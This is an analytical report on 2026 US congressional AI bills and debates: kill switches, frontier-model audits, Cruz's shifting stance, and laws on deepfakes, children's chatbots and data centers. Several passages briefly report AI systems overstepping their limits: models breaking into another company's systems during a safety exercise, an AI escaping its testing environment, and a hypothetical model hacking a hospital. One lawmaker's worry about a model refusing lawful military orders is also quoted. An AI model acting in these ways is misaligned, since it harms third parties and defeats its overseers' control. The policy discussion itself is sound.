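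The Lieu–Moran bill would require very little at this stage. The company would need a working off switch, but it would have no incident to report and the homeland security secretary could not yet order anything, because the bill counts only what happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. If the released model later broke into a hospital's network on its own, the company would have 15 days to report it and the secretary could order a shutdown. It is less clear whether the same rules would apply if a criminal told the model to do it. That might depend on whether the damage reached $100 million.

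Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to follow its own published framework in deciding whether to release the model. If it released the model, it would have to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk and the results, but could redact details that would help an attacker. Its licensed assessor would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary could stop the release. But a model that can break into computers does not necessarily pose a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. An attack on a power grid could easily exceed the bill's threshold of $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while a long series of ordinary thefts might never do so. Unless the secretary issued an emergency order, the company could release the model without anyone's approval.

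The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, would make the company show that it had taken reasonable precautions, and the government could block the release. The outcome would depend on whether the final text treats hacking as a catastrophic risk. Cantwell's framework does list AI-enabled cyberattacks among the dangers that federal standards must address. Under her plan, the company would have to wait for an audit, and hers is the only one of the two that would make approval a normal condition of release. But NIST would still have to write the standards, so nobody knows what a model with this ability would have to do to pass.

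### The sponsors' words and their texts

Lieu and Moran have described their bill as broader than it is. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says the secretary could order a shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". That wording suggests the power covers the model in the example, but under the bill the secretary has to wait for an incident. Lieu's reference to authority "to shut down rogue AI models" was closer to the text, since a rogue model has already done something wrong.

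In August, Lieu told CNBC that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026 because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the bill excludes "structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that this covers its models' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a safety exercise. The government could reasonably answer that the exercise stopped being a controlled test once the models reached another company's computers. The bill's text is dated July 13, ten days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, so they probably wrote the exclusion before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A committee could fix the exclusion with one sentence in markup.

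*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, calling an AI system's recent escape from its developer's testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, the developer would probably have to report such an escape to the Commerce Department, but the report would be confidential. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. Congress and the president would get an annual summary without company names, but the first would not be due until January 2028, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the summaries.

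Trahan said in September that the bill would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than inside the national security agencies. That is true of final emergency orders and of the frameworks and audits, which companies must publish with redactions. But the bill doesn't require the commerce secretary to publish provisional orders, and it exempts licensed assessors' reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests.

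Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves startups alone. That is true of the expensive duties, but the risk reports and the 72-hour rule apply to every developer above the computing threshold, "regardless of size", as *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favorable analysis from Policy Gradients, notes. Few startups can afford that much computing, so Franklin only slightly overstates how narrow the bill is.

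The bill is also slower than some of its sponsors suggest. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said, "This is a four-alarm fire. We need to take action now." But companies would have a year from the bill's passage to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. The emergency power, the part of the bill that best fits his description, has no such delay.

Hawley's remark about "a little more process" understates a bill that would make companies hand over their code on demand and ask officials to consider nationalizing the industry. His letter with Blumenthal overstates the bill by presenting it as an answer to swarms of rogue agents. The bill would only help the government understand those agents better, and it includes no shutdown power.

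Klobuchar and Cruz describe their bill differently, and people outside the Senate talks have no published text to check their statements against. Klobuchar spoke of "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems", while Cruz wrote on X about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. Cruz's version sounds much narrower and might not cover a model whose main danger is hacking.

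Cantwell's statements closely match her framework, though consistency is easier when there is no bill. Her position has become stricter over the year. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill by the Indiana Republican Todd Young that would direct the government to develop *voluntary* testing standards. She has not specified the penalties, which her aide said could be civil or criminal. That is a large gap in a proposal that depends on stopping companies from releasing unaudited models.

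### Objections and replies

People who want stricter rules can point out that most of these powers are optional. Under the FRONTIER Act and the Lieu–Moran bill, a cabinet secretary "may" issue an order. Those secretaries serve President Trump, who in September called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The FRONTIER Act would also make the commerce secretary's orders the only way for federal officials, including a future president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as written, that clause could block some of the Homeland Security shutdowns that Lieu and Moran want.

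Subramanyam conceded that the FRONTIER Act was "not perfect" but said the country needed a bill that could pass and get the president's signature. Trahan told her September audience that it was only a start and that more should follow. Their defense is reasonable for the bill's reporting duties, which Congress could strengthen later. It's less convincing for overriding state laws, because states would lose some powers at once and stronger federal rules might never come.

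The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers, but Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objected that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would surely become an active one. The sponsors could hardly deny this, since their bill orders the department to recommend permanent oversight, but they would say that Congress should have test results before it decides what to regulate. The blog also noted that the bill provides no new money, which makes it harder to see how the department would test every large model well.

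The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed assessors who are independent of the AI industry and skilled enough to judge it, and there may not be many. The bill allows for a shortage. The largest companies don't have to hire an assessor until a year after the government licenses one with room for a client, so the requirement never begins if no suitable organization applies. Federal auditors must also report annually on whether the market for assessors is working.

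The computing threshold is a more serious weakness. It measures how much computing went into training a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. As developers learn to train better models with less computing, a dangerous model could fall below 10^26 operations and not be covered by either the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it. Lieu and Moran handle this better, because Homeland Security would update their definitions every year.

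Industry groups also question workability, because companies may face different rules in every state. The Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, argues that a federal framework must override state laws to do any good. Whether he is right depends partly on how strong the federal rules are, and Lieu and Cantwell both make strong federal rules a condition of overriding state laws.

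The remaining objection is that regulation favors large firms, which can pay for lawyers and auditors more easily than smaller rivals can. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's draft had already drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups by mid-June. Franklin replies that the FRONTIER Act ties its heavier duties to spending on AI, so small companies can build products "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Subramanyam is also helping found a House caucus for small AI businesses, so at least one sponsor has a reason to protect them.

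Exempting small companies weakens safety protections, though. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, the exemption depends on a company's revenue from its AI in the previous calendar year. A well-funded newcomer could spend far more than $100 million on computing, release a very capable first model and have no duty to keep an off switch until at least the following year.

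## The case for light regulation and staying ahead of China

Members of Congress who wanted few new AI rules held the more powerful posts in 2026. They included House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, either of whom could hold up an AI safety bill without winning a vote against it.

Legislators who favor light regulation usually begin with the internet. Congress chose to regulate it lightly in the 1990s, and American companies came to dominate it. These legislators say AI is at a similar stage, except that China is now close behind and will not wait. They argue that new rules would slow American developers down and put Congress in charge of details it could easily get wrong, because it understands AI less well than developers do. Developers already have to obey the same laws as everyone else, so these legislators want Congress to leave them alone unless someone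 can point to a specific danger that current law doesn't cover.

That argument combines three claims:

1. Restraint would cost the United States its lead over China.
2. Existing law and self-regulation are enough.
3. The warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated, or serve the companies that make them.

Members often make all three claims in a single interview, but each can be true without the others. A senator who takes the danger very seriously may still think that an American pause would only let China build the dangerous system first.

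### The lead over China

On September 13, 2026, CNN's Jake Tapper pressed Johnson about a call by leading AI executives for a global slowdown. Johnson rejected a pause in development, saying, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that losing the lead would have "serious national security implications for every American family" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

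Cruz also argues that the winning nation's values will spread with AI, so a Chinese victory would be "devastating for global values." He told AI summits run by Axios and Politico that AI was coming "whether you like it or not" and that the only question was which nation would win (Senate Commerce Committee, *We Must Do Both*).

The case is most persuasive when its supporters accept that AI may be catastrophic. If an AI that escapes control would harm Americans wherever it was built, and China will build it regardless, then an American pause would give up the lead without preventing the harm. In Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI described Cruz's thinking in roughly these terms. He said that if either country's AI leads to catastrophe, "we're in the same boat", so Cruz's priority is to beat China.

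Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, holds a milder version of this view. He told reporters that it was "not unreasonable for us to expect to have some guardrails", according to Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026). But he did not want the guardrails to slow development, because then "China will win". Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, also opposed slowing down and wanted companies to put their engineering effort into safety instead.

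Johnson and Sheehy were both arguing against a slower pace, and the China argument works much better against that than against rules in general. A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours, for example, would take a large developer very little time. The argument also works poorly against a slowdown that China joins, which is what the executives had asked for. Johnson rejected a transnational AI agency, but he expected Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another" when they met later that month, so he evidently thought some agreement with China was possible.

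Some Republicans argue for stricter rules as a way to stay ahead of China. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Representative Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, each have a bill to tighten export controls on AI chips, which limit whom American chipmakers can sell to. Mast assumes that chips sold to Chinese companies for civilian work will also serve the Chinese military. Both bills had broad bipartisan support, but neither had become law by late June 2026, according to Sen. Banks's office (2026).

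Lawmakers now use the phrase "AI arms race" habitually. In January 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said at a markup that the country was "in an AI arms race with China". Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes the remark as routine. Earlier that month, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, said at a hearing that he worried such words were already losing their impact.

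Critics of the race argument include Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard. He told The Wash (2025) that describing AI development as an arms race benefits only tech tycoons, and that stricter policy could help the country.

### Existing law and self-regulation

The second claim is that current law already covers most of what people do with AI, and that the companies can manage the rest.

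Cruz set out the first part in a 2023 hearing statement, which Vote Smart publishes in full. He cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which protects the information that credit agencies hold about consumers, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination. Both apply whether a person or software does the work, so an employer who rejects applicants because they are black breaks the law even if software sorts the résumés. On this view, a new law specifically for AI would mostly add paperwork, which would burden small companies most.

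Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argued from history for light regulation in testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He asked whether AI would be "born free", as personal computers and the internet largely were, or born inside "a regulatory cage". He regarded state laws as part of the cage and asked Congress to block them for a "learning period".

Sheehy also prefers one federal standard to fifty state ones. At an event held by the conservative site Townhall, he told fellow conservatives who like state regulation to look at Europe, where he said a patchwork of national internet rules had led to economic hardship (WCBM's *At Townhall Live, Lawmakers Say Trump's Federal AI Framework Is Critical*). Cruz draws a different lesson from Europe, blaming "government technocrats micro-managing AI businesses" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover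 of AI*). A strict federal law could meet Sheehy's complaint that Europe had too many sets of rules, but not Cruz's that the rules were too heavy.

Existing law deals best with harms that have a victim and somebody to sue, and less well with loss of control. Neither of the two laws Cruz named would require a developer to check that it can shut its model down, and a lawsuit afterward would do little to help if it couldn't.

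Cruz was also wary of officials who tried to use existing law. In the same 2023 statement he called the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI "a clear abuse of authority", arguing that such aggressive policing of AI would need new authority from Congress. If so, existing law covers less than his main argument suggests, and he was asking Congress not to extend it.

Johnson is the leading advocate of the second part, self-regulation. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said of the companies on September 15. "If they want to slow it down, they should." *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) lists the reasons he gave on television two days earlier. He said the companies have a responsibility to make their products safe and can stop work whenever they like. He also said they disagree among themselves about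 what the guardrails should be, and that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than they are to understand the technology. He wanted Trump, members of Congress and the companies' leaders to meet and work out a solution.

These are reasonable grounds for distrusting a law written in a hurry, but weaker grounds for expecting the companies to restrain themselves. The four largest AI developers had just endorsed slowing down, and Johnson answered that nobody was preventing them. But each would still fear losing ground to its rivals, which is the main reason the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill want a law.

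Johnson was less opposed to legislation than his best-known remark suggests. He told NBC on September 13 that "we have to put up some guardrails" and that he would call the House back to vote on AI "if we had a solution". Members had already introduced several bills, including the FRONTIER Act, so he presumably meant a solution that his party and the companies could accept.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was retiring from the Senate, also wanted to start with industry. He told Roll Call that the companies needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves, and that anyone who broke the resulting rules should face consequences. Congress could then write some of those rules into law. Johnson, by contrast, spoke of self-regulation mainly as a reason for Congress to hold back.

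Critics of the second claim point to how little Congress has done. In remarks his office published in July 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu said he could not name "a single law passed this term by House Republican leadership" with guardrails on AI. He was exaggerating, because a 2025 law that Cruz wrote requires websites to take down deepfake pornography, but that law does not address how companies build frontier models.

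### Doubts about the warnings

Johnson thinks the warnings are exaggerated. Asked on September 15 about President Trump's posts calling the danger a "hoax", he said, "We've all seen this movie before", and noted that the election was 49 days away. He said Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). But Johnson was denying a prediction that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had not made. Hubinger had warned of a risk, and a person can be fairly confident of being alive in ten years and still find a one-in-ten chance of dying by then unacceptable.

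Other Republicans question the companies' motives. In interviews for Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026), Cruz said he had heard a lot of "what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking means trying to profit from government favors instead of from a better product. He said the companies were asking the government to take charge of everything and "lock us into market dominance".

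Rick Scott of Florida said businesses asked him for regulation all the time when he was governor, and that they really meant "I don't want any competition". He added that people with families shouldn't be building something that would kill them, which may mean he doubts the developers believe their own warnings. Budd wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

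This suspicion is reasonable up to a point, because regulation can favor large firms and several of the companies issuing warnings also asked for legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. The charge of self-interest also fits some of the people involved badly. Jacob Coxon, for example, had already quit his research job at Anthropic when he said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Companies have also backed light regulation, so if their support discredits a policy, it discredits that one too. When Cruz published a plan for light regulation in September 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies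 that embraced the approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025).

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks the warnings are more believable because they come from AI companies. He told Fox News that Americans don't normally hear businesses say "we got some concerns about our own products", and that people pay attention when they do.

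But more than a dozen Republicans told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story. "It's not a hoax," Tillis said, and he advised anyone telling the president otherwise to look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who usually stay close to Trump, disagreed with him on the record. John Kennedy of Louisiana described what he called "The Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us".

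Reporters who stop members in corridors and elevators don't get a representative sample, so these interviews can't show how many Republicans hold each view. But they do show that rejecting the warnings and opposing strict rules are separate positions. Some Democrats criticize Trump but also reject the most extreme warnings. Tim Kaine of Virginia told Fox News that Trump didn't know what he was talking about, but also that there was no need to be "complete doomsdayers".

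The table shows what seven Republicans said about each claim. A dash means that the member made no clear statement on the claim in the interviews and speeches described here.

| Member | Restraint would help China | Existing law and self-regulation are enough | The warnings are exaggerated or self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Yes | Mostly, though he told NBC that some guardrails were needed | Exaggerated |
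| Cruz | Yes | Yes in 2023; by September 2026 he was negotiating a safety bill | Often self-serving, though he found one "highly disturbing" |
| Sheehy | Yes | No, he expects some guardrails | — |
| Budd | Yes | — | Possibly self-serving |
| Scott | — | — | Self-serving |
| Tillis | — | Industry should go first, with some rules then becoming law | No |
| Kennedy | — | No, he has a "kill switch" bill | No |

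### Ted Cruz, 2023 to 2026

Cruz has talked about AI in public for longer than most of his colleagues, and says he held the first congressional hearing on it in 2016. His position matters more than most because of the committee he leads. Since 2023, his language on AI has changed considerably while his proposals have stayed much the same.

In the 2023 statement, he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering about AI building a weapon of mass destruction" and said AI was computer code, "not a murderous robot". His best-remembered line, "the biggest existential risk we face is ourselves", was apparently about Congress. In the next sentence, he said Congress understood so little about AI that it would do more harm than good. He proposed that legislators "pause before we regulate".

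He also listed earlier inventions that had caused panic, including cars, typewriters and weaving machines, and said that people had adapted each time. Cars are an awkward example for him because Americans adapted to them partly through driver's licenses, speed limits and federal safety standards.

Cruz acted on these views in 2024, when senators were considering the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill, which had support from both parties and from industry, would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. At a markup, Cruz offered an amendment to replace the bill with a ten-year bar on President Biden's executive order on AI and anything like it. No other senator supported him, according to Axios.

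Cruz had more success outside the committee. Party leaders had hoped to attach several AI bills to legislation that had to pass by the end of the year, but a few Republican senators, including him, objected, and the bills were left out. Cruz said he saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the institute bill, said nobody had ever offered a "substantive objection" to it.

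Cruz also opposed a bill by John Thune that would have had NIST watch for dangerous uses of AI and let the Commerce Department enforce the rules. He blamed such bills on far-fetched warnings from "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies". He made this charge of self-interest at least two years before the September 2026 interviews.

By 2025 Cruz was chairman. On his podcast he asked Elon Musk how likely machines were to take over, and Musk put the odds at 10 to 20 percent. Cruz replied that the country was in a race with China and that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese" (transcript in PolitiQuote's *We're in a race to win AI*). In May he said it would be "catastrophic" if China won that race (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

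That September he published a five-part framework and a bill to begin carrying it out, the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product without following every rule that would normally apply. Under Cruz's bill, AI companies could ask federal agencies for exemptions from regulations that got in their way. "A regulatory sandbox is not a free pass," he told a hearing, as Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI 'Sandbox' to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reported. The bill includes safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Will AI's Future be American?*. In an accompanying op-ed, he argued that long-term growth and wide use of American AI would keep the country ahead. The bill would relax existing rules, and it would not set up a testing program for frontier models like the one Hawley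 and Blumenthal proposed.

Cruz has been more willing to regulate AI when children are involved. In July 2026, while campaigning in Iowa for Ashley Hinson, a Republican Senate candidate, he called for rules on children's use of chatbots while still encouraging the industry to grow (States Newsroom's *Sen. Ted Cruz calls for regulating kids' use of AI chatbots* (2026)).

After Coxon resigned, Cruz said on ABC's *The View* on September 9 that he found Coxon's comments "highly disturbing". He repeated Musk's estimate, this time with the reaction "Holy crap", according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). *'재앙적 AI 위험'...美 의회 "규제법 준비" vs 국방부 "과도한 조치* (정, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also told ABC he was preparing a bill on "catastrophic risks", and that he and his fellow negotiators were considering tests of powerful models with government experts.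 In a post on X that week, he named biological and nuclear threats, though three years earlier he had called talk of AI and weapons of mass destruction fearmongering.

Cruz was negotiating this draft with Thune and Klobuchar, and it built on a bill those two had moved through committee in the previous Congress. So he was helping to write a successor to the kind of bill he had fought in 2024. If he supports the draft's power to block unsafe models, that is a larger change than anything he said on television. But without a published text, nobody outside the talks could tell which parts were his.

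The draft would still override state AI laws, which Cruz had tried to block in 2025. He told Politico that week that he still preferred American killer robots to Chinese ones (Nellis, 2026, *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*). Nellis, who founded and sold an AI company, suggested not building any. That same month, Cruz objected on the Senate floor to an AI safety bill. Two weeks after calling a researcher's warning disturbing, he described the companies' requests for regulation as rent-seeking. These opinions are consistent, since the danger may be real and the companies may still want a law that hurts their rivals. But his alarm on *The View* was a poor guide to which rules he would accept.

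By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." He said any markup would have to wait until after the election and that he was "frustrated by that". He could have held a markup without that agreement, but the bill would still have needed Democratic votes on the floor.

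## The case for dealing first with harms already happening

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images of real people). It was already law when Senate talks on catastrophic risk stalled in September 2026. Many legislators who speak about AI risk mean this kind of harm, along with chatbots that befriend children, lost jobs, surveillance and rising electricity bills.

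They argue that Congress should start with these harms because they have already happened and don't need to be forecast. Their victims can also testify. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports on Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Legislators also know how to keep a product away from minors or make a website remove a picture, but nobody is as sure what a law would have to require to keep a superintelligent system under control.

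The evidence is better for some of these harms than for others. A fake nude is itself evidence of the harm, but the number of jobs AI has destroyed is harder to establish. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) reports 54,000 American layoffs attributed to AI in a single year, but a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. When a child dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the conversations are on record, but the family and the company often dispute in court how far those conversations caused the death.

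### A distraction, or one concern among several

Some people go further and say that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from these victims. The best-known version of this argument comes from the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who were responding to a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. They said the letter focused on imagined future risks and ignored the harm AI systems were already doing.

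Members of Congress rarely make this argument so bluntly. Jay Obernolte came fairly close in 2023, when he often told people that the main danger of AI was more ordinary things such as the loss of privacy, not an army of evil robots with red laser eyes. Three years later he co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which covers AI systems that escape human control.

Legislators more commonly hold both concerns. Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, began a long post on X in 2026 with lost jobs, children's well-being and privacy, then turned to loss of control, which he said could have "an even more frightening impact". Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote the bill on federal testing of advanced AI, and each also leads a bill to protect children online. For these senators, the only conflict between the two concerns is how to divide their time.

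### The House meeting of April 2026

A House meeting on April 16, 2026 shows how many different things members can mean by AI risk. Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with company executives and academics. Its chairman, Eric Burlison, called it an "informal discussion" about how America could win the global competition in AI, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). The members soon moved on to other subjects. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an Associated Press story that Rep. Dave Min's office reposted, describes what eight of them raised:

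| Member | What the member raised |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (D-Va.) | Federal workers may be giving chatbots sensitive government data |
| William Timmons (R-S.C.) | Whether using someone's likeness to create pornography with AI should be illegal |
| John McGuire (R-Va.) | A model might stop American forces from taking lethal action because of its "moral" conclusions |
| Yassamin Ansari (D-Ariz.) | The use of AI in the war with Iran, and its energy use and effects on the climate |
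| Dave Min (D-Calif.) | Constituents will soon feel the effects, and there could be "a revolution" if Congress does not prepare |
| Maxwell Frost (D-Fla.) | AI could cure diseases, but Congress may fail to set guardrails in time |
| Eli Crane (R-Ariz.) | Whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction" |
| Eric Burlison (R-Mo.) | Praise for AI in factories, and how districts can attract AI companies |

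McGuire and Ansari both talked about war, but he feared that AI would refuse to help American forces, and she was troubled that those forces were using it. Min and Frost both thought Congress was moving too slowly, though neither named a bill in the remarks the story quotes. The most widely shared worry was about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because it was good at hacking. The members' concerns otherwise overlapped little. Walkinshaw's falls to the Oversight Committee, Timmons's to Judiciary, McGuire's to Armed Services, and Ansari's question about energy to Energy and Commerce.

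So eight members could agree that AI was worrying without being any closer to agreeing on a bill. Congress had already passed a law that directly addressed only one of their concerns. The Take It Down Act had made it a crime to publish the kind of image Timmons described, but not to create one.

### From a high school to the Take It Down Act

In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had used AI to make nude pictures of them. One of the girls, 14-year-old Francesca Mani, began to campaign with her mother for a law. In January 2024 she appeared in Washington with Representatives Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, and Tom Kean Jr., her Republican congressman, to support Morelle's bill on the subject, which did not pass.

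Cruz had a similar case in Texas. A classmate had made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, also 14, and the images stayed on Snapchat for months until Cruz's office intervened. He and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, with both girls at the press conference. The bill made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

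The Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December, but the House did not, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it again in February, also without a recorded vote. In March Melania Trump held a roundtable on Capitol Hill with Mani and Berry, and the next day President Trump praised the bill in his address to Congress. The House passed it 409–2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. Burlison, who would chair the AI roundtable a year later, cast one of the two votes against it.

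Fox (2025), in *Gottheimer will co-chair new House Dem commission on AI*, calls the Take It Down Act "far less controversial" than the fight over state AI laws that year. Digital rights groups warned that its 48-hour deadline would lead websites to delete lawful material rather than check it, and they could point to Trump's statement to Congress that he planned to use the law himself. But Meta, Snap and TikTok supported the bill, and few legislators wanted to be seen opposing it.

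### Chatbots and children

Hawley's GUARD Act, which he introduced in October 2025, also began with grieving families. That September, Megan Garcia told a Senate hearing about her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself after forming an attachment to a chatbot. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves attended the Judiciary Committee's markup of the bill on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The committee approved the bill 22–0.

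The bill would ban AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, for anyone under 18. Companies would face criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offense if their chatbots produced sexual material for minors or encouraged them toward violence. Companies would also have to verify every user's age, K-12 Dive reports, so the bill would affect adults who have never used an AI companion.

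NetChoice, a technology industry group, called the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" and said that requirement would force companies to store identity documents that criminals could steal, according to Roll Call. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that parents could not give consent and that users wrongly judged to be under 18 could not appeal. It also thought the bill defined "companion" so loosely that cautious companies might block teenagers from getting homework help. *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reports that Hawley complained to Fox News of "vociferous" last-minute lobbying by the industry and threatened to force a floor vote.

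The Senate put the bill on its calendar on May 11. At the end of June it had still not voted on the bill, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critical analysis from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank.

By then other bills were competing with the GUARD Act. On June 23 John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced a broader bill on chatbot safety for children, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Andy Kim and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, followed with another in July. On June 29 the House passed the KIDS Act, an online safety package that includes parental controls for chatbots. The vote was 267–117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds needed under the fast procedure the House used.

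The House's KIDS Act would require online platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms, while a rival Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would impose a duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that some senators opposed the House bill as too weak, while free-speech groups thought it went too far. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026), but the two chambers still had to settle their differences. In mid-November, senators hoped to use the annual defense bill to pass online safety measures (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

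In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and blamed them on a "legislative reflex" to protect children from every new technology. McQue found that technology companies were helping to write these state laws while trying to exempt some of their own main products, so companies may be able to weaken popular bills even when they can't stop them.

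### The data center bill

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in 2026. Supporters mostly talk about household costs and the environment. Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, said data centers were "straining our grid" and "dirtying our air and water", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

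But the bill is also about AI itself. It would halt new data centers until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Cheaper electricity alone would therefore not end the halt, and members of Congress who wanted data centers built could disagree for years about which AI law would meet that requirement.

In June Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, surprised colleagues by endorsing a national moratorium on data centers during a debate on more modest bills. Few followed him, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated". The committee prepared to vote on energy legislation without a moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*).

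Neither chamber has passed the bill, which expires in early January. On November 17, two weeks after the election, Pingree and other members urged its passage at a press conference outside the Capitol. One of them was Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for most major House debates. If he chairs that committee next year, a new version of the bill would have an influential supporter, but it would still need the support of Jeffries, 60 senators and the president, who wants more data centers.

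### Why one bill passed

The amount of talk does not explain these results well. Data centers were a major issue in the midterm elections, and voters approved nearly every local measure restricting them. The Take It Down Act got far less attention, yet it also became law.

Named victims help a bill pass, but the GUARD Act had them too, as well as a unanimous committee vote. It differs from the Take It Down Act mainly in what it would require of companies. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a particular picture after a complaint, a small job that large platforms already did for other illegal material. The GUARD Act would require companies to check the age of every user, which is expensive and gives both privacy groups and the industry a reason to oppose the bill. The data center bill would demand even more of companies, because it would stop them from building what they need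 to grow.

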